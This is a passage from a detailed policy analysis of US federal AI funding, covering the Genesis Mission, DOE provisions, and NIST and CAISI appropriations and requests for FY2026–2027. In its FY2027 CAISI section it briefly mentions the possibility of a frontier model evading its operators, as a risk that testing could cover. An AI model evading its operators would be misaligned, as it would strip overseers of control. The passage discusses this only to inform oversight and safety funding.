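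The larger one provides $150 million, available until 30 September 2026, according to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025). The department was to work with industry to prepare its national laboratories' data for training AI models. MeriTalk quotes the law's requirement that the data be "structured, cleaned and preprocessed". The money was also to start work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering, available to researchers through a shared cloud service. eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models* reported that the department planned a consortium of public and private partners to carry out this work.

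The other provision gives $115 million to the department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The money is for speeding up "nuclear national security missions through artificial intelligence" and is available until September 2029 (AGORA, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008*, 2025).

The two provisions total $265 million, more than 26 times CAISI's annual ceiling, though the agencies have several years to use part of it. Neither reserves money for testing models for dangerous abilities. The NNSA provision is broad enough that the agency might use some of the money to check whether a commercial model reveals nuclear secrets, since preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is one of its missions. But the law describes the purpose as using AI to advance those missions, which suggests weapons design and simulation rather than the risks of AI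 itself.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, the administration's largest AI research program. The program aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Energy Department builds the shared computing platform, and other agencies contribute data, laboratories and grants. The President's science adviser coordinates the agencies, including NSF and NIST, according to the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025).

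An executive order cannot appropriate money, and a passage in this one, quoted by Glenn Lockwood, who follows government supercomputing, makes the agencies' efforts to draw in private companies "subject to available appropriations". But unlike most of the Action Plan's tasks on frontier risk, the mission soon had publicly announced funding. The Energy Department committed more than $320 million in December 2025 to AI models, robotics and automated laboratories, and in March 2026 it invited researchers to apply for another $293 million, according to GovConWire, a trade outlet for government contractors. In June it added a $1 billion partnership with Japan.

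The department announced the 278 winning projects from the March competition at a summit on 22 July 2026. The largest award, for work on AI and nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. That is about $20 million a year, twice what Congress has allowed for CAISI.

### Whether the $5 billion is new

The same day, Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The announcement does not divide the total among agencies, but other sources provide much of the breakdown. The American Institute of Physics's *White House science vision puts individuals before institutions* (2026) reports the sums for Energy, Defense and NASA. UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), written by a lobbyist for an association of universities and companies, reports those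 for NSF. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, gives its own figure in *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026).

| Agency | Amount | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| Defense Department | over $1.3 billion | FY2027 funds, which Congress had not yet appropriated |
| Defense Department | over $200 million | FY2026 funds, "on track" for commitment |
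| National Institutes of Health | over $1.2 billion | FY2026 funds already obligated and FY2027 funds planned, with no split between them |
| NSF | $400 million | Network of laboratories that researchers can run remotely |
| NSF | $83 million | Awards for data infrastructure |
| NSF | up to $100 million | Possible future program for datasets |
| Energy Department | over $250 million | Research awards from the department's budget |
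| NASA | over $100 million | Administrator's estimate for the next few years |

These items add up to about $3.6 billion, and none of the three sources accounts for the rest. Private commitments may explain part of the gap, although they should not count toward the $5 billion, which the White House described as federal. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the mission's consortium, some of it perhaps in services rather than cash. Google, for example, offered $40 million in AI use and cloud credits. Including the consortium's commitments would still bring the total to only about $4.4 billion.

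The pledge brought no new appropriation. UIDP wrote that Congress had provided only an original $300 million for the mission, that the President had requested $1 billion for the next year, and that it was "not yet clear where the funding will come from". *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee on the day of the announcement that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also acknowledged that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

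Part of the $5 billion was FY2026 money that agencies already had and had chosen, or were about to choose, to spend on AI for science. NIH says its funding is "aligned to these challenge areas", which could describe research it would have supported anyway. Another large part was FY2027 money that did not yet exist. The grants were new money for the laboratories that won the 278 awards, but for the federal research budget as a whole, the announcement changed either what the money was for or only what the White House called it.

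UIDP reported that congressional staff feared the administration would take money from programs Congress had already funded. At the hearing, members cited a report in *Nature* alleging that about $1.5 billion of NSF's money was moving to White House initiatives such as Genesis. Kratsios referred them to NSF. The administration was also asking Congress to cut NSF by more than half for FY2027. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, told Tech Policy Press that the $293 million competition was "a good thing to do" but worried about announcing it alongside such a cut. If the cut passed and Genesis kept its share, less would remain for NSF's other work, including research on AI safety.

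### Whether any of it pays for safety testing

The Genesis Mission organizes its work around national challenges, and UIDP counts 33 of them. In July, the White House described 18, which range from childhood cancer and the electric grid to weapons components and space data. None of the 18 is about testing frontier models for dangerous abilities or finding out how such models work.

The closest is a challenge on biological threats, in which six agencies, including NIST, are to use AI to spot unusual biological signals early, trace them to a source and speed up countermeasures. This would reduce the harm from an engineered pathogen whether or not an AI model had helped to make it, so it addresses frontier risk in a broad sense. It would not show which models can give that help, which is the purpose of CAISI's evaluations.

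NIST's part in the mission has little to do with CAISI either. In August 2026 NIST signed an agreement with the Energy Department and offered two centers it runs with MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centers for the government. One will develop AI agents for factories, starting with drone production. The other will develop agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids, water plants and similar systems and repair the damage. NIST is putting $20 million into the two centers, according to its announcement of the award. That is twice CAISI's annual ceiling, although both projects are to last two years. The cyber center could help defend against attackers who use frontier models, but NIST's description of its contribution doesn't mention CAISI or model testing.

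A Genesis project will probably test the models it builds, if only to see whether they correctly predict things like the strength of an alloy. That is different from testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make nerve gas. Without a breakdown of the 278 awards by purpose, it is impossible to rule out that a few fund safety research. But the White House has not named safety research as a purpose of the awards, and no identified part of the $5 billion pays for the testing tasks in the Action Plan.

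### The case that a plan needs no money of its own

There is a fair argument that July 2025 was too early to criticize the plan for lacking money. Only Congress can appropriate funds, and a plan is meant to direct how agencies use the funds and powers they already have. The White House had also sent its FY2026 request to Congress before it published the plan, so the FY2027 request was the first regular one that could reflect it. That request included an extra $16.1 million for CAISI, which NIST justified by citing the plan, according to the House Science Committee.

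The defense justifies the missing sums but not the missing deadlines, since setting a deadline costs nothing. The White House set one in July 2026, when a memo from Kratsios and Vought gave every agency with at least $3 billion in research funds 90 days to submit an action plan on matters such as longer grants and the use of prizes. The Action Plan could have set a similar deadline for the DARPA program or for CAISI's first round of tests, so that an agency that had done nothing after a year would have missed it.

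A second defense is that CAISI's budget understates what the government spends because it leaves out relevant work elsewhere, above all at the Energy Department. The department's weapons laboratories hold the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is dangerous or merely wrong, and CAISI cannot easily reproduce that knowledge. The plan tells CAISI to work with agencies that have the relevant expertise.

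The FY2026 request table from the Department of Energy (2025) has no line for testing AI models, so it is hard to tell how much funding for that work would change. NNSA's nonproliferation account is the most likely source of money for testing AI models for nuclear risks. The White House requested $2,284.6 million for that account, 4.6 percent less than in FY2025. A new line for "critical and emerging technologies" would have received $2 million. Testing a few models would use a tiny share of the nonproliferation account, so little can be inferred about testing funds from the account's size or the proposed cut.

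Congress has also restricted NNSA's spending on AI. Under the defense authorization act for FY2026, that spending, including on computers, "may only be used to support the nuclear security missions" of NNSA, according to the statutory text reproduced by CustomsMobile. Tests for nuclear risks should qualify, but it would be harder to justify tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack on a bank or with a pathogen. According to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, the rest of the Energy Department remains free to set up AI research programs for national security. Outside bodies may use NNSA's resources for a lasting program of that kind if they pay the full cost and the work does not interfere with the laboratories' nuclear missions. If CAISI wanted the weapons laboratories to run a large program of cyber or biological tests on those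 terms, CAISI or another agency would have to pay for it.

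## How Congress rejected the 2026 cuts

Congress began acting on the FY2026 request in July 2025, a week before the White House published the Action Plan. The House CJS subcommittee approved a bill with $1,279.8 million for NIST, and two days later the Senate Appropriations Committee approved one with $1,604.5 million. Both amounts exceeded the President's request of $832.0 million and the $1,157.0 million enacted for FY2025. The January 2026 law provided $1,847.1 million, more than either bill. But earmarks made up nearly all of the increase, and NIST's own laboratories received slightly less than the year before.

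### The House and Senate bills

MeriTalk reported that the House subcommittee had decided to "toss aside" the proposed cuts. The subcommittee did so for NIST's total and for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which kept its $175.0 million, but not for the laboratories. In the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272*, which explains the bill, the research account rises to $980.0 million, but $271.6 million of that is for earmarks. That left about $708.4 million for the laboratories, $149 million less than in FY2025 and within about $1 million of the President's request. House appropriators had accepted almost all of the proposed cut to the laboratories, but the earmarks obscured it in the account's total. The subcommittee's chair, Hal Rogers of Kentucky, said that Congress was "right-sizing federal government agencies", which is a more accurate description of the laboratories'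 share of the bill than "toss aside".

Within that smaller budget, the committee recommended up to $10 million for CAISI, mainly to assess China's progress. CAISI was to measure the abilities of Chinese frontier models, estimate the gap between them and American models and how it might change, look for vulnerabilities, and find out whether China was exploiting American models to speed up its own progress. The committee also wanted a report, within 90 days of the law's enactment, on the staff and resources this work would need. Separately, and without specifying an amount, it told NIST to keep developing voluntary standards and tests for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation". Alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, so this instruction came closer to addressing the loss of human control than anything in Lutnick's statement.

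The Senate Appropriations Committee directed NIST to give priority to testing for abilities with "the potential to cause large-scale catastrophic harm". It also encouraged the agency to build the capacity to test the most capable models before their release, and to work toward doing so with companies during FY2026. *Senate Report 119-44* discusses CAISI under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations", although Lutnick had removed the word "safety" from the center's name a month earlier.

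The Senate committee provided $6 million for this, compared with the House's "up to" $10 million. It is unclear whether this was a cut. The committee said the money would "further expand" NIST's AI work, and it separately kept funding for the agency's basic AI research at the FY2024 level. The $6 million was an addition if that level already included CAISI's earlier funding. Otherwise, it was $4 million less than the center's existing ceiling, even though the committee was asking for more testing. The committee also gave NIST several other AI tasks, including a database of AI-generated content, work on AI-enabled scams, and tools to stop people from ordering dangerous genes.

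The table compares the two bills with the final agreement, in millions of dollars.

| | House committee | Senate committee | Final agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NIST total | 1,279.8 | 1,604.5 | 1,847.1 |
| Research account, with earmarks | 980.0 | 1,006.6 | 1,249.2 |
| CAISI | up to 10.0 | 6.0 | up to 10.0 |
| NIST's AI research | at least the FY2025 level | the FY2024 level | at least 55.0, including CAISI |

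The Senate committee approved its bill by 19 votes to 10, splitting over the FBI's headquarters rather than science or AI. A week earlier, the committee had voted 21–6 for the bill, according to Axios. Senators then changed their votes after the committee adopted an amendment by Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, to stop the administration from moving the headquarters anywhere but the approved site in Maryland. The committee removed the amendment by a single vote, and senators changed their votes on the bill again.

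### The shutdown

The House and Senate had not agreed on a CJS bill when FY2026 began on 1 October, so NIST had no new appropriation during the 43-day shutdown. Without new appropriations, an agency must generally send home employees whose work does not protect life or property, although it can sometimes continue projects with money left from earlier years. The law that ended the shutdown in November provided full-year funding for agriculture, military construction, veterans and Congress itself, according to LegiList. It funded NIST and most of the government only until 30 January.

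The delay affected NIST's schedule more than its funding. Its research appropriation does not expire at the end of the fiscal year, so the agency could still spend the whole sum later. But stopgap laws normally bar new activities, and almost a third of the year had passed before NIST had a regular budget. The stopgap funded the laboratories at the FY2025 rate of $857.2 million a year, while the final law gave them $843.9 million. Another full-year stopgap would have given them $13.3 million more, though NIST would have had less to repair its buildings.

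Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, opposed more stopgap funding bills for a different reason. She argued that they gave the administration more discretion over spending, and that a law setting precise sums for specific projects would restrain it best.

### A large majority for a package of three bills

The Appropriations Committees released the final text on 5 January 2026. It combined the CJS bill with two others, one for energy and water and one for the interior and the environment. The House passed the package 397 to 28 on 8 January. The Senate passed it 82 to 15 on 15 January, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026), and President Trump signed it on 23 January. It became Public Law 119-74, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related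 Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

The White House endorsed the package before the House voted. In the debate, Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee, quoted its statement calling the bill "a win for the American taxpayer". The package gave NIST more than twice what the administration had requested. The administration may still have wanted a smaller budget for NIST, but Cole said the package spent less overall than the stopgap then in force, and a veto would have risked a second shutdown at the end of the month.

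These majorities are weak evidence of what Congress thought about AI testing, because the package also paid for the FBI, national parks, nuclear weapons and flood control, among other things. The House's terms for debate provided for a separate vote on keeping the CJS bill, but even that bill covered everything from police grants to NASA, and the House allowed no amendments on the floor. The House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6938* (2026) lists 40 amendments that members had proposed, on subjects from Mexican wolves to the Attorney General's salary. None of them concerned NIST or AI, so none proposed to cut or increase CAISI's funding.

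### Where the extra $690.1 million went

NIST's total funding grew by 60 percent in a year. The table breaks down the increase by component, in millions of dollars, based on NIST's budget slides.

| | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 |
| Research earmarks | 0 | 405.3 | +405.3 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
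| Construction, NIST's own facilities | 87.8 | 128.0 | +40.2 |
| Construction earmarks | 0 | 257.9 | +257.9 |
| **Total** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **+690.1** |

Earmarks account for $663.2 million, or 96 percent, of the increase in NIST's budget. Without them, the budget grew by $26.9 million, a little over 2 percent, and all of that growth was for construction and repairs. Funding for the laboratories, which pays for the AI work, fell by 1.6 percent. If prices rose by 3 percent, that funding could buy about 4 percent less than the year before.

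NIST cannot use the earmarks to make up the difference. Under the bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), the research earmarks "may not be transferred for any other purpose". NIST also has to oversee the projects, and the House committee told it to do so as carefully as it would with any other outside partner. The law lets the agency use up to 1 percent of the construction earmarks for administration but has no such provision for the $405.3 million in research earmarks, so NIST probably has to use its own staff and budget to oversee those projects.

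The earmarks also explain how a compromise between two bills could exceed both of them, since it appears to have funded both chambers' projects. The House committee had set aside $271,572,366 for research projects, and the final law provides $405,331,366. The difference is in whole thousands, $133,759,000, so negotiators probably kept the whole House list and added one from the Senate. The construction earmarks seem to have come from the Senate alone. The House bill had none, and if the Senate committee kept the manufacturing programs level, its total leaves exactly the final amount for construction.

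By the same arithmetic, the Senate committee appears to have wanted about $872.9 million for the laboratories. If so, the final $843.9 million was a compromise much closer to the Senate's position than to the House's.

Compared with the President's request, Congress restored $136.7 million for NIST's laboratories, $175.0 million for the manufacturing partnership and $40.2 million for buildings. Without the laboratory money, the laboratories would have lost hundreds of positions. Compared with FY2025, Congress restored earmarks, which the full-year stopgap had removed, at more than twice their FY2024 level of $303.0 million. It did not return the laboratories to any earlier level of funding. They received $890.5 million in FY2023, 5 percent more than in FY2026 even before adjusting for inflation.

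Few of the announcements separated earmarks from the rest of NIST's funding. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* of January 2026, the committee's Democrats wrote that the bill rejected a $150 million cut to NIST's research and invested $1.25 billion "to spur research advances in cutting-edge fields". Nearly a third of that money was earmarks. The Senate Commerce Committee release from Maria Cantwell reported a 21 percent increase for NIST over FY2024, but the release's own figures, which also included earmarks, showed a rise of more than 26 percent. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a release from Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the growth from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion a major increase for an agency "developing tech policy". The American Institute of Physics normally leaves earmarks out, and it notes in *FY2026 National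 Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025) that Congress has put large amounts of them into NIST's budget in recent years.

### The $55 million and the $10 million

In the law's explanatory statement, Congress provided "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's existing work on AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes both figures.

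NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI research, most of which takes place outside CAISI. Up to $10 million of that can go to CAISI. Cantwell's release lists $10 million for CAISI and "a further $45 million" for NIST's other AI work, which is the minimum for that work if CAISI receives the full $10 million. If NIST spends only $4 million on CAISI, it must spend at least $51 million on the rest.

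The bill provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI. Describing $55 million as CAISI's budget therefore overstates the center's maximum more than fivefold, and adding the two figures to get $65 million counts CAISI's money twice. Published accounts have made smaller errors. MacKenzie wrote that the bill allotted "up to $55 million" for NIST's AI work, which understates the commitment because $55 million was the minimum. A letter from House members that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in April correctly includes CAISI's $10 million in the $55 million, but describes it as "allocated" to the center when it was only a maximum.

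The FY2026 floor of $55 million was still an improvement on the FY2024 wording, which named no sum, so outsiders could not check whether NIST had complied. The agency's budget justification had given no total for AI, so it is hard to tell whether $55 million was more than NIST had been spending. The floor is about 6.5 percent of the laboratory budget, and because that budget shrank, any increase for AI had to be taken from other laboratory work.

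CAISI's funding ceiling stayed at $10 million, the amount Congress had set in March 2024, when the institute was a few months old and had no agreements to test companies' models. The negotiators took the amount and the words "up to" from the House version. They described the money's purpose with the Senate's broader phrase, "to advance AI research, standards, and testing", instead of the House's focus on Chinese and American models.

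CAISI still had to follow the House's instructions. The opening of the statement, reproduced in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, keeps the language of both committee reports in effect unless otherwise noted. COSSA (2026) likewise treats the earlier directives as part of the final agreement. CAISI therefore had to do the work the Senate wanted on catastrophic harm and testing before release, as well as the comparisons and forecasts of Chinese AI that the House wanted. The report on what the House's evaluations would require was due by 23 April 2026, three months after Congress decided how much the center could spend on them.

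### Who asked for the money, and why

Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied most directly for NIST's AI work. In 2025 it led a letter asking for a larger NIST budget, which two dozen advocacy groups, academic institutions and AI companies signed, according to MacKenzie. The companies had reason to sign even if they weren't concerned about catastrophe, because they use NIST's standards and would rather deal with one federal testing office than with many. The group also lobbied for export enforcement and for computing resources for researchers.

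Its president, Brad Carson, called budgets "a statement of priorities" after the House vote and said that lawmakers of both parties were prioritizing American leadership on AI. He listed standards for evaluating AI risk first among his examples, but the funding increases did not follow that order. The export control bureau received $235 million, $44 million more than in FY2025, while CAISI's ceiling did not change. Carson's claim about leadership is easier to defend, because leadership was the reason appropriators gave most often.

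Republicans mostly spoke of competition. Cole said the bill would help counter China's growing investment in research and would support emerging technologies, including AI. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, emphasized American competitiveness, high-tech exports and private investment. Her committee's Republican majority said that NIST's $1.85 billion would "maintain U.S. leadership in cutting-edge fields", naming quantum science and AI, and singled out the manufacturing partnership. The House Appropriations Committee majority's summary gave the NIST total without a reason.

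Democrats spoke more about defending science from the President. They listed AI among the fields that NIST's research would advance, after carbon dioxide removal. Nearly the same sentence had appeared before the final deal, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* of July 2025. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* lists grants against violent crime and job creation first among its reasons for supporting the bill. Grace Meng of New York, the senior Democrat on the CJS subcommittee, praised the manufacturing partnership on the House floor for creating and preserving jobs. DeLauro stressed research funding, above all the $4.8 billion that Congress had added to the President's request for NSF, and Congress's control over spending.

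In their opening speeches, Cole, DeLauro, Rogers and Meng did not name NIST or mention the testing of AI models. Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, came closest to discussing AI risk when, speaking for the energy and water bill, she warned that AI and data centers should not "take our society down dangerous roads without a roadmap". Most of her speech was about electricity and water bills. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, described AI as a race with China that the United States needed more energy to win.

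Local projects had more open support. Frank Mrvan of Indiana thanked the committee for police funding in his district, and Mark Alford of Missouri said he was proud of what the bill delivered for his district. Neither was talking about NIST, but its budget includes many of the bill's earmarks for such projects. Federal Budget IQ counts more than $1.7 billion in earmarks in the CJS bill. NIST's total $663.2 million, almost two-fifths of that, although the agency receives little more than 2 percent of the bill's money. Many members who voted to give NIST twice its requested budget were presumably protecting a project at a university or research center at home.

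Some people in Congress wanted AI tested for severe dangers. The Senate committee's directive on catastrophic harm is too specific to be boilerplate, and the House committee's mention of alignment suggests that the interest extended beyond one party or chamber. But that interest produced instructions rather than money, and the instructions had less legal force than the commitments to manufacturing and local projects. The law itself provides the $175.0 million for the manufacturing partnership and requires NIST to pay for each earmarked project in the amount listed, while both AI figures appear only in the explanatory statement. That statement also forbids NIST to reduce the number of active manufacturing centers.

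## The 2027 budget: more for the testing center, less for NIST

President Trump asked Congress in April 2026 to give NIST $853.9 million for FY2027, less than three months after signing a law that gave it $1,847.1 million. The request repeated most of what Congress had just rejected, including a large cut to the laboratories and an end to federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. The main change from the previous year was in AI testing. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists more than a dozen cuts and only one program increase, of $16.1 million and 34 positions for CAISI.

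About two-thirds of the $993.2 million drop would come from leaving out earmarks, which the administration also left out of its FY2026 request. Without earmarks, NIST's budget would fall by 28 percent, from $1,183.9 million to $853.9 million. Funding for the laboratory programs would fall by 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The $729.2 million is $22.0 million more than the administration requested for them for FY2026, mostly because of the CAISI increase.

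The White House again blamed climate work, saying the cuts would end "wasteful spending" at an agency with a "radical climate agenda", according to the science policy reporter McKenzie (2026) in *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*. NIST itself justified its two largest cuts in emerging technology as a way to meet its legal duties "in the most cost-effective manner possible" and concentrate on measurement science, without mentioning climate.

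### The laboratories under the request

For FY2027, NIST divided its research account into seven new programs instead of the previous three parts and gave AI its own line. The table groups the figures by field, in millions of dollars. The FY2026 column shows how NIST divided the funding Congress enacted.

| Field | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Artificial intelligence, including CAISI | 56.0 | 73.0 | +17.0 |
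| Quantum science and technology | 90.0 | 62.0 | −28.0 |
| Biotechnology and biomanufacturing | 57.4 | 38.0 | −19.4 |
| Communications networks | 47.2 | 43.1 | −4.1 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 85.0 | −3.0 |
| Fundamental and applied metrology | 253.1 | 204.5 | −48.6 |
| All other laboratory programs | 252.2 | 223.6 | −28.6 |
| **Total** | **843.9** | **729.2** | **−114.7** |

NIST's laboratory programs outside AI would lose $131.7 million, about a sixth of their funding. The largest cut would be to metrology, the science of measurement, which is the core of the agency's mission.

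NIST nevertheless wrote that the request "protects investments in critical, emerging, and digital technologies", and named the first five fields in the table. Four of those five would lose money. The claim is easiest to defend for quantum technology, which would get $62.0 million, the same as in FY2025 but much less than in FY2026. Biotechnology would fall below its FY2025 level of $41.1 million. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) summed up the President's whole budget as "boosting AI, quantum research and VA modernization", which may be right for the government overall but not for quantum research at NIST.

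The FY2027 request would abolish no positions in the research account, whereas the FY2026 request would have abolished 579. NIST had already reduced the account from 2,675 positions in FY2025 to 2,450 in FY2026, and the CAISI increase would bring it to 2,484. In quantum technology and biotechnology, the savings would come from contracts, grants, supplies and equipment rather than from staff.

### What NIST has been spending on AI

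The new AI line also fills a gap in the FY2026 justification, which gave no total for AI. NIST assigned $51.0 million of its FY2025 appropriation to AI but obligated only $38.2 million, about three-quarters. Across the whole research account, it obligated $843.9 million, nearly as much as the $857.2 million appropriated. NIST gives no reason for the shortfall in AI. The hiring freeze is a likely one, since the program had 81 positions but only enough staff to fill 67 for the full year.

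NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million for AI in FY2026, $14.0 million more than that year's appropriation, by using money left from earlier years. That money would run out after a year, so NIST could not use it to pay for permanent staff. This plan weakens one possible argument against the proposed increase, that the leftover balance shows NIST was slow to spend what it had.

The $55 million minimum that Congress set for NIST's AI work in FY2026 was 8 percent more than NIST had assigned to AI the year before and 44 percent more than it had obligated. Congress therefore required some growth in AI work even while it cut the laboratories overall.

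The justification also records $4.3 million that NIST received from the General Services Administration in FY2025 for "IT modernization". Together with the $5.7 million transferred under the same description in FY2024, this equals the $10.0 million that the Technology Modernization Fund had awarded for the AI Safety Institute. Both transfers were therefore very likely part of that award, although NIST does not name the project.

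### What the increase for CAISI would buy

NIST would split the increase between rapid testing ($11 million) and research and published evaluations ($5 million). The rapid tests would check American and foreign systems for "performance capabilities, vulnerabilities, and national security threats", including cyber, chemical and biological threats. NIST also wants CAISI to analyze frontier models from China and assess AI progress in the United States and abroad.

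Only part of the $11 million would therefore pay for tests of dangerous abilities. The description would also cover a comparison of how well Chinese and American models write software. NIST does not list loss of human control among the purposes, which is consistent with Lutnick's June 2025 statement and the Action Plan's list of national security risks. The wording would still allow CAISI to test for it, since a model that evades its operators could count as a vulnerability or a threat.

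The purpose of the $5 million, almost a third of the increase, is less clear. NIST says it would pay for evaluations of frontier models while "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". On a generous reading, CAISI would publish more of its ordinary work, and the rest of the phrase is there for political reasons. But the Action Plan had told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, so the money could also pay for tests of political content. Those tests may help a buyer choose a model, but they would not show whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

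The 34 positions are mostly technical. Fourteen are for AI research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists, and two are for senior specialists in offensive cyber work. The others include computer scientists, data scientists, two physical scientists, a standards architect and a few administrators. The technical and managerial jobs pay $143,913 or $169,279. NIST assumed hiring would take time, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 people working the full year.

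Pay and benefits would take $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. The next largest items are $3.0 million for research and development contracts, $2.1 million for other outside services, $1.9 million for communications, utilities and similar charges, and $1.8 million for equipment. NIST gives no separate figure for computing power, which CAISI would need to run large numbers of tests.

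As its measure of success, NIST chose the number of reports it publishes on frontier models:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports with the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reports without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first year, the increase would produce four more reports, at about $4 million each. That figure overstates the cost per report, because CAISI also does work it cannot publish, such as confidential tests for companies or classified work with other agencies. A more serious flaw in the measure is that all reports count equally, from a short comparison of two chatbots to months of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. If CAISI were under pressure to meet the target, it would have reason to choose the easier work.

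CAISI's share of NIST's AI budget would grow from about a fifth to more than a third. The rest of NIST's AI work would stay at about $46 million. As in the previous year, the organization charts at the front of NIST's budget justification did not include the center.

### Why the new total is both $27 million and $28 million

The justification describes the $16 million increase as an addition to "the existing base of $11 million", for a total of $27 million. In June 2026, however, NIST told its advisory committee that CAISI would grow "from $11.0 M to $28.0 M".

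The difference comes from an adjustment for rising costs. NIST's AI budget would grow by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. The House Science Committee explained that only $16.053 million of that is the program increase for CAISI. The other $0.947 million is NIST's estimate of the extra cost of its existing AI work. The June figure appears to add the whole $17.0 million to CAISI's base, but the cost adjustment applies to all of NIST's AI staff, so $27 million is the better total.

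The base is also odd because it exceeds the "up to" $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI for FY2026. NIST's documents fit two explanations. NIST may have given the center slightly more than the ceiling, since it assigned $56.0 million to AI, $1 million above the required minimum, and the extra million may have gone to CAISI. Or NIST may have started from the $10 million ceiling and included the cost adjustment in the base. That would give $10.947 million, and adding the program increase would bring the total to exactly $27.0 million. In that case, the June slide counted the adjustment twice.

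The request includes two separate sums of $11 million, CAISI's existing base and the new money for rapid testing. The House Science Committee's briefing paper confuses the two by describing the requested increase as including "a base of $11 million".

### Biological testing and the cut to biotechnology

The administration requested a $19.4 million cut to biotechnology, which is larger than the increase it requested for CAISI. Since biological weapons are among the threats CAISI is supposed to test for, the cut might seem to offset the increase.

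Most of the biotechnology program has little to do with weapons, though. NIST uses it to develop measurements and reference materials for making drugs, specialty chemicals and biomaterials. The program also covers the security of genomic data and the use of AI in biology, which are closer to CAISI's work. The justification does not give the program a role in testing AI models, so cutting its budget would not directly cancel any such test.

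The indirect effect depends on the kind of test. NIST would keep all 150 of its biotechnology positions, so CAISI could still ask these scientists to write questions and judge a model's answers. More convincing tests check whether a model enables people to carry out laboratory work they could not do without it. These tests require benches, materials and trained supervisors, but the request would cut supplies, equipment and contracts. NIST's biologists would also have less outside help with their own projects, which might leave them less time for CAISI.

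CAISI's new positions would not clearly make up for this. None has "biologist" in its title, while two are for specialists in cyber offense. The titles are weak evidence of what CAISI could do, since the two physical scientists might be chemists and an evaluation scientist could have trained in biology. The center could also use its $3.0 million for research contracts to hire outside experts. But only $0.6 million of the increase is for goods and services from other federal bodies, the category that would cover paying another agency to run tests.

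The biotechnology program would receive $3.1 million less than in FY2025, a cut of about 8 percent. The cut would mostly reverse a recent increase and is unlikely to end biological testing at CAISI. Its most likely effect is to make the center more dependent on the Energy Department, on contractors and on the companies whose models it tests. Relying on the companies would be the worst of these, because the center's value lies partly in its independence.

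### The April letter

On 21 April 2026, before the House wrote its bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its CJS subcommittee to ask for more funding. The signers included groups worried about severe AI risks, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, as well as two universities, a software trade association and several companies, including Workday. No leading frontier model developer signed under its own name.

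They asked for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work and said Congress should maintain and increase the FY2026 levels. They named interpretability, testing, security and evaluation as the work to fund, but based their case mainly on competitiveness and the administration's own priorities, which was a sensible approach to a Republican committee.

The letter had two weaknesses as a budget request. It did not specify an amount, so a committee could add $1 million and claim to have met the request. It also gave NIST's FY2026 funding as $1.85 billion without separating the $663.2 million in earmarks, so appropriators could maintain the total by funding local projects and still cut the laboratories. The signers could have endorsed the $16.1 million that the White House had just requested for CAISI, but they did not mention it.

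### The House bill

Nine days later, on 30 April, the House CJS subcommittee approved its FY2027 bill 8 to 6, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat against. The full committee approved it 32 to 28 on 13 May, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill, the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), compares with the request as follows, in millions of dollars.

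| | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | House committee bill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory programs | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Research earmarks | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
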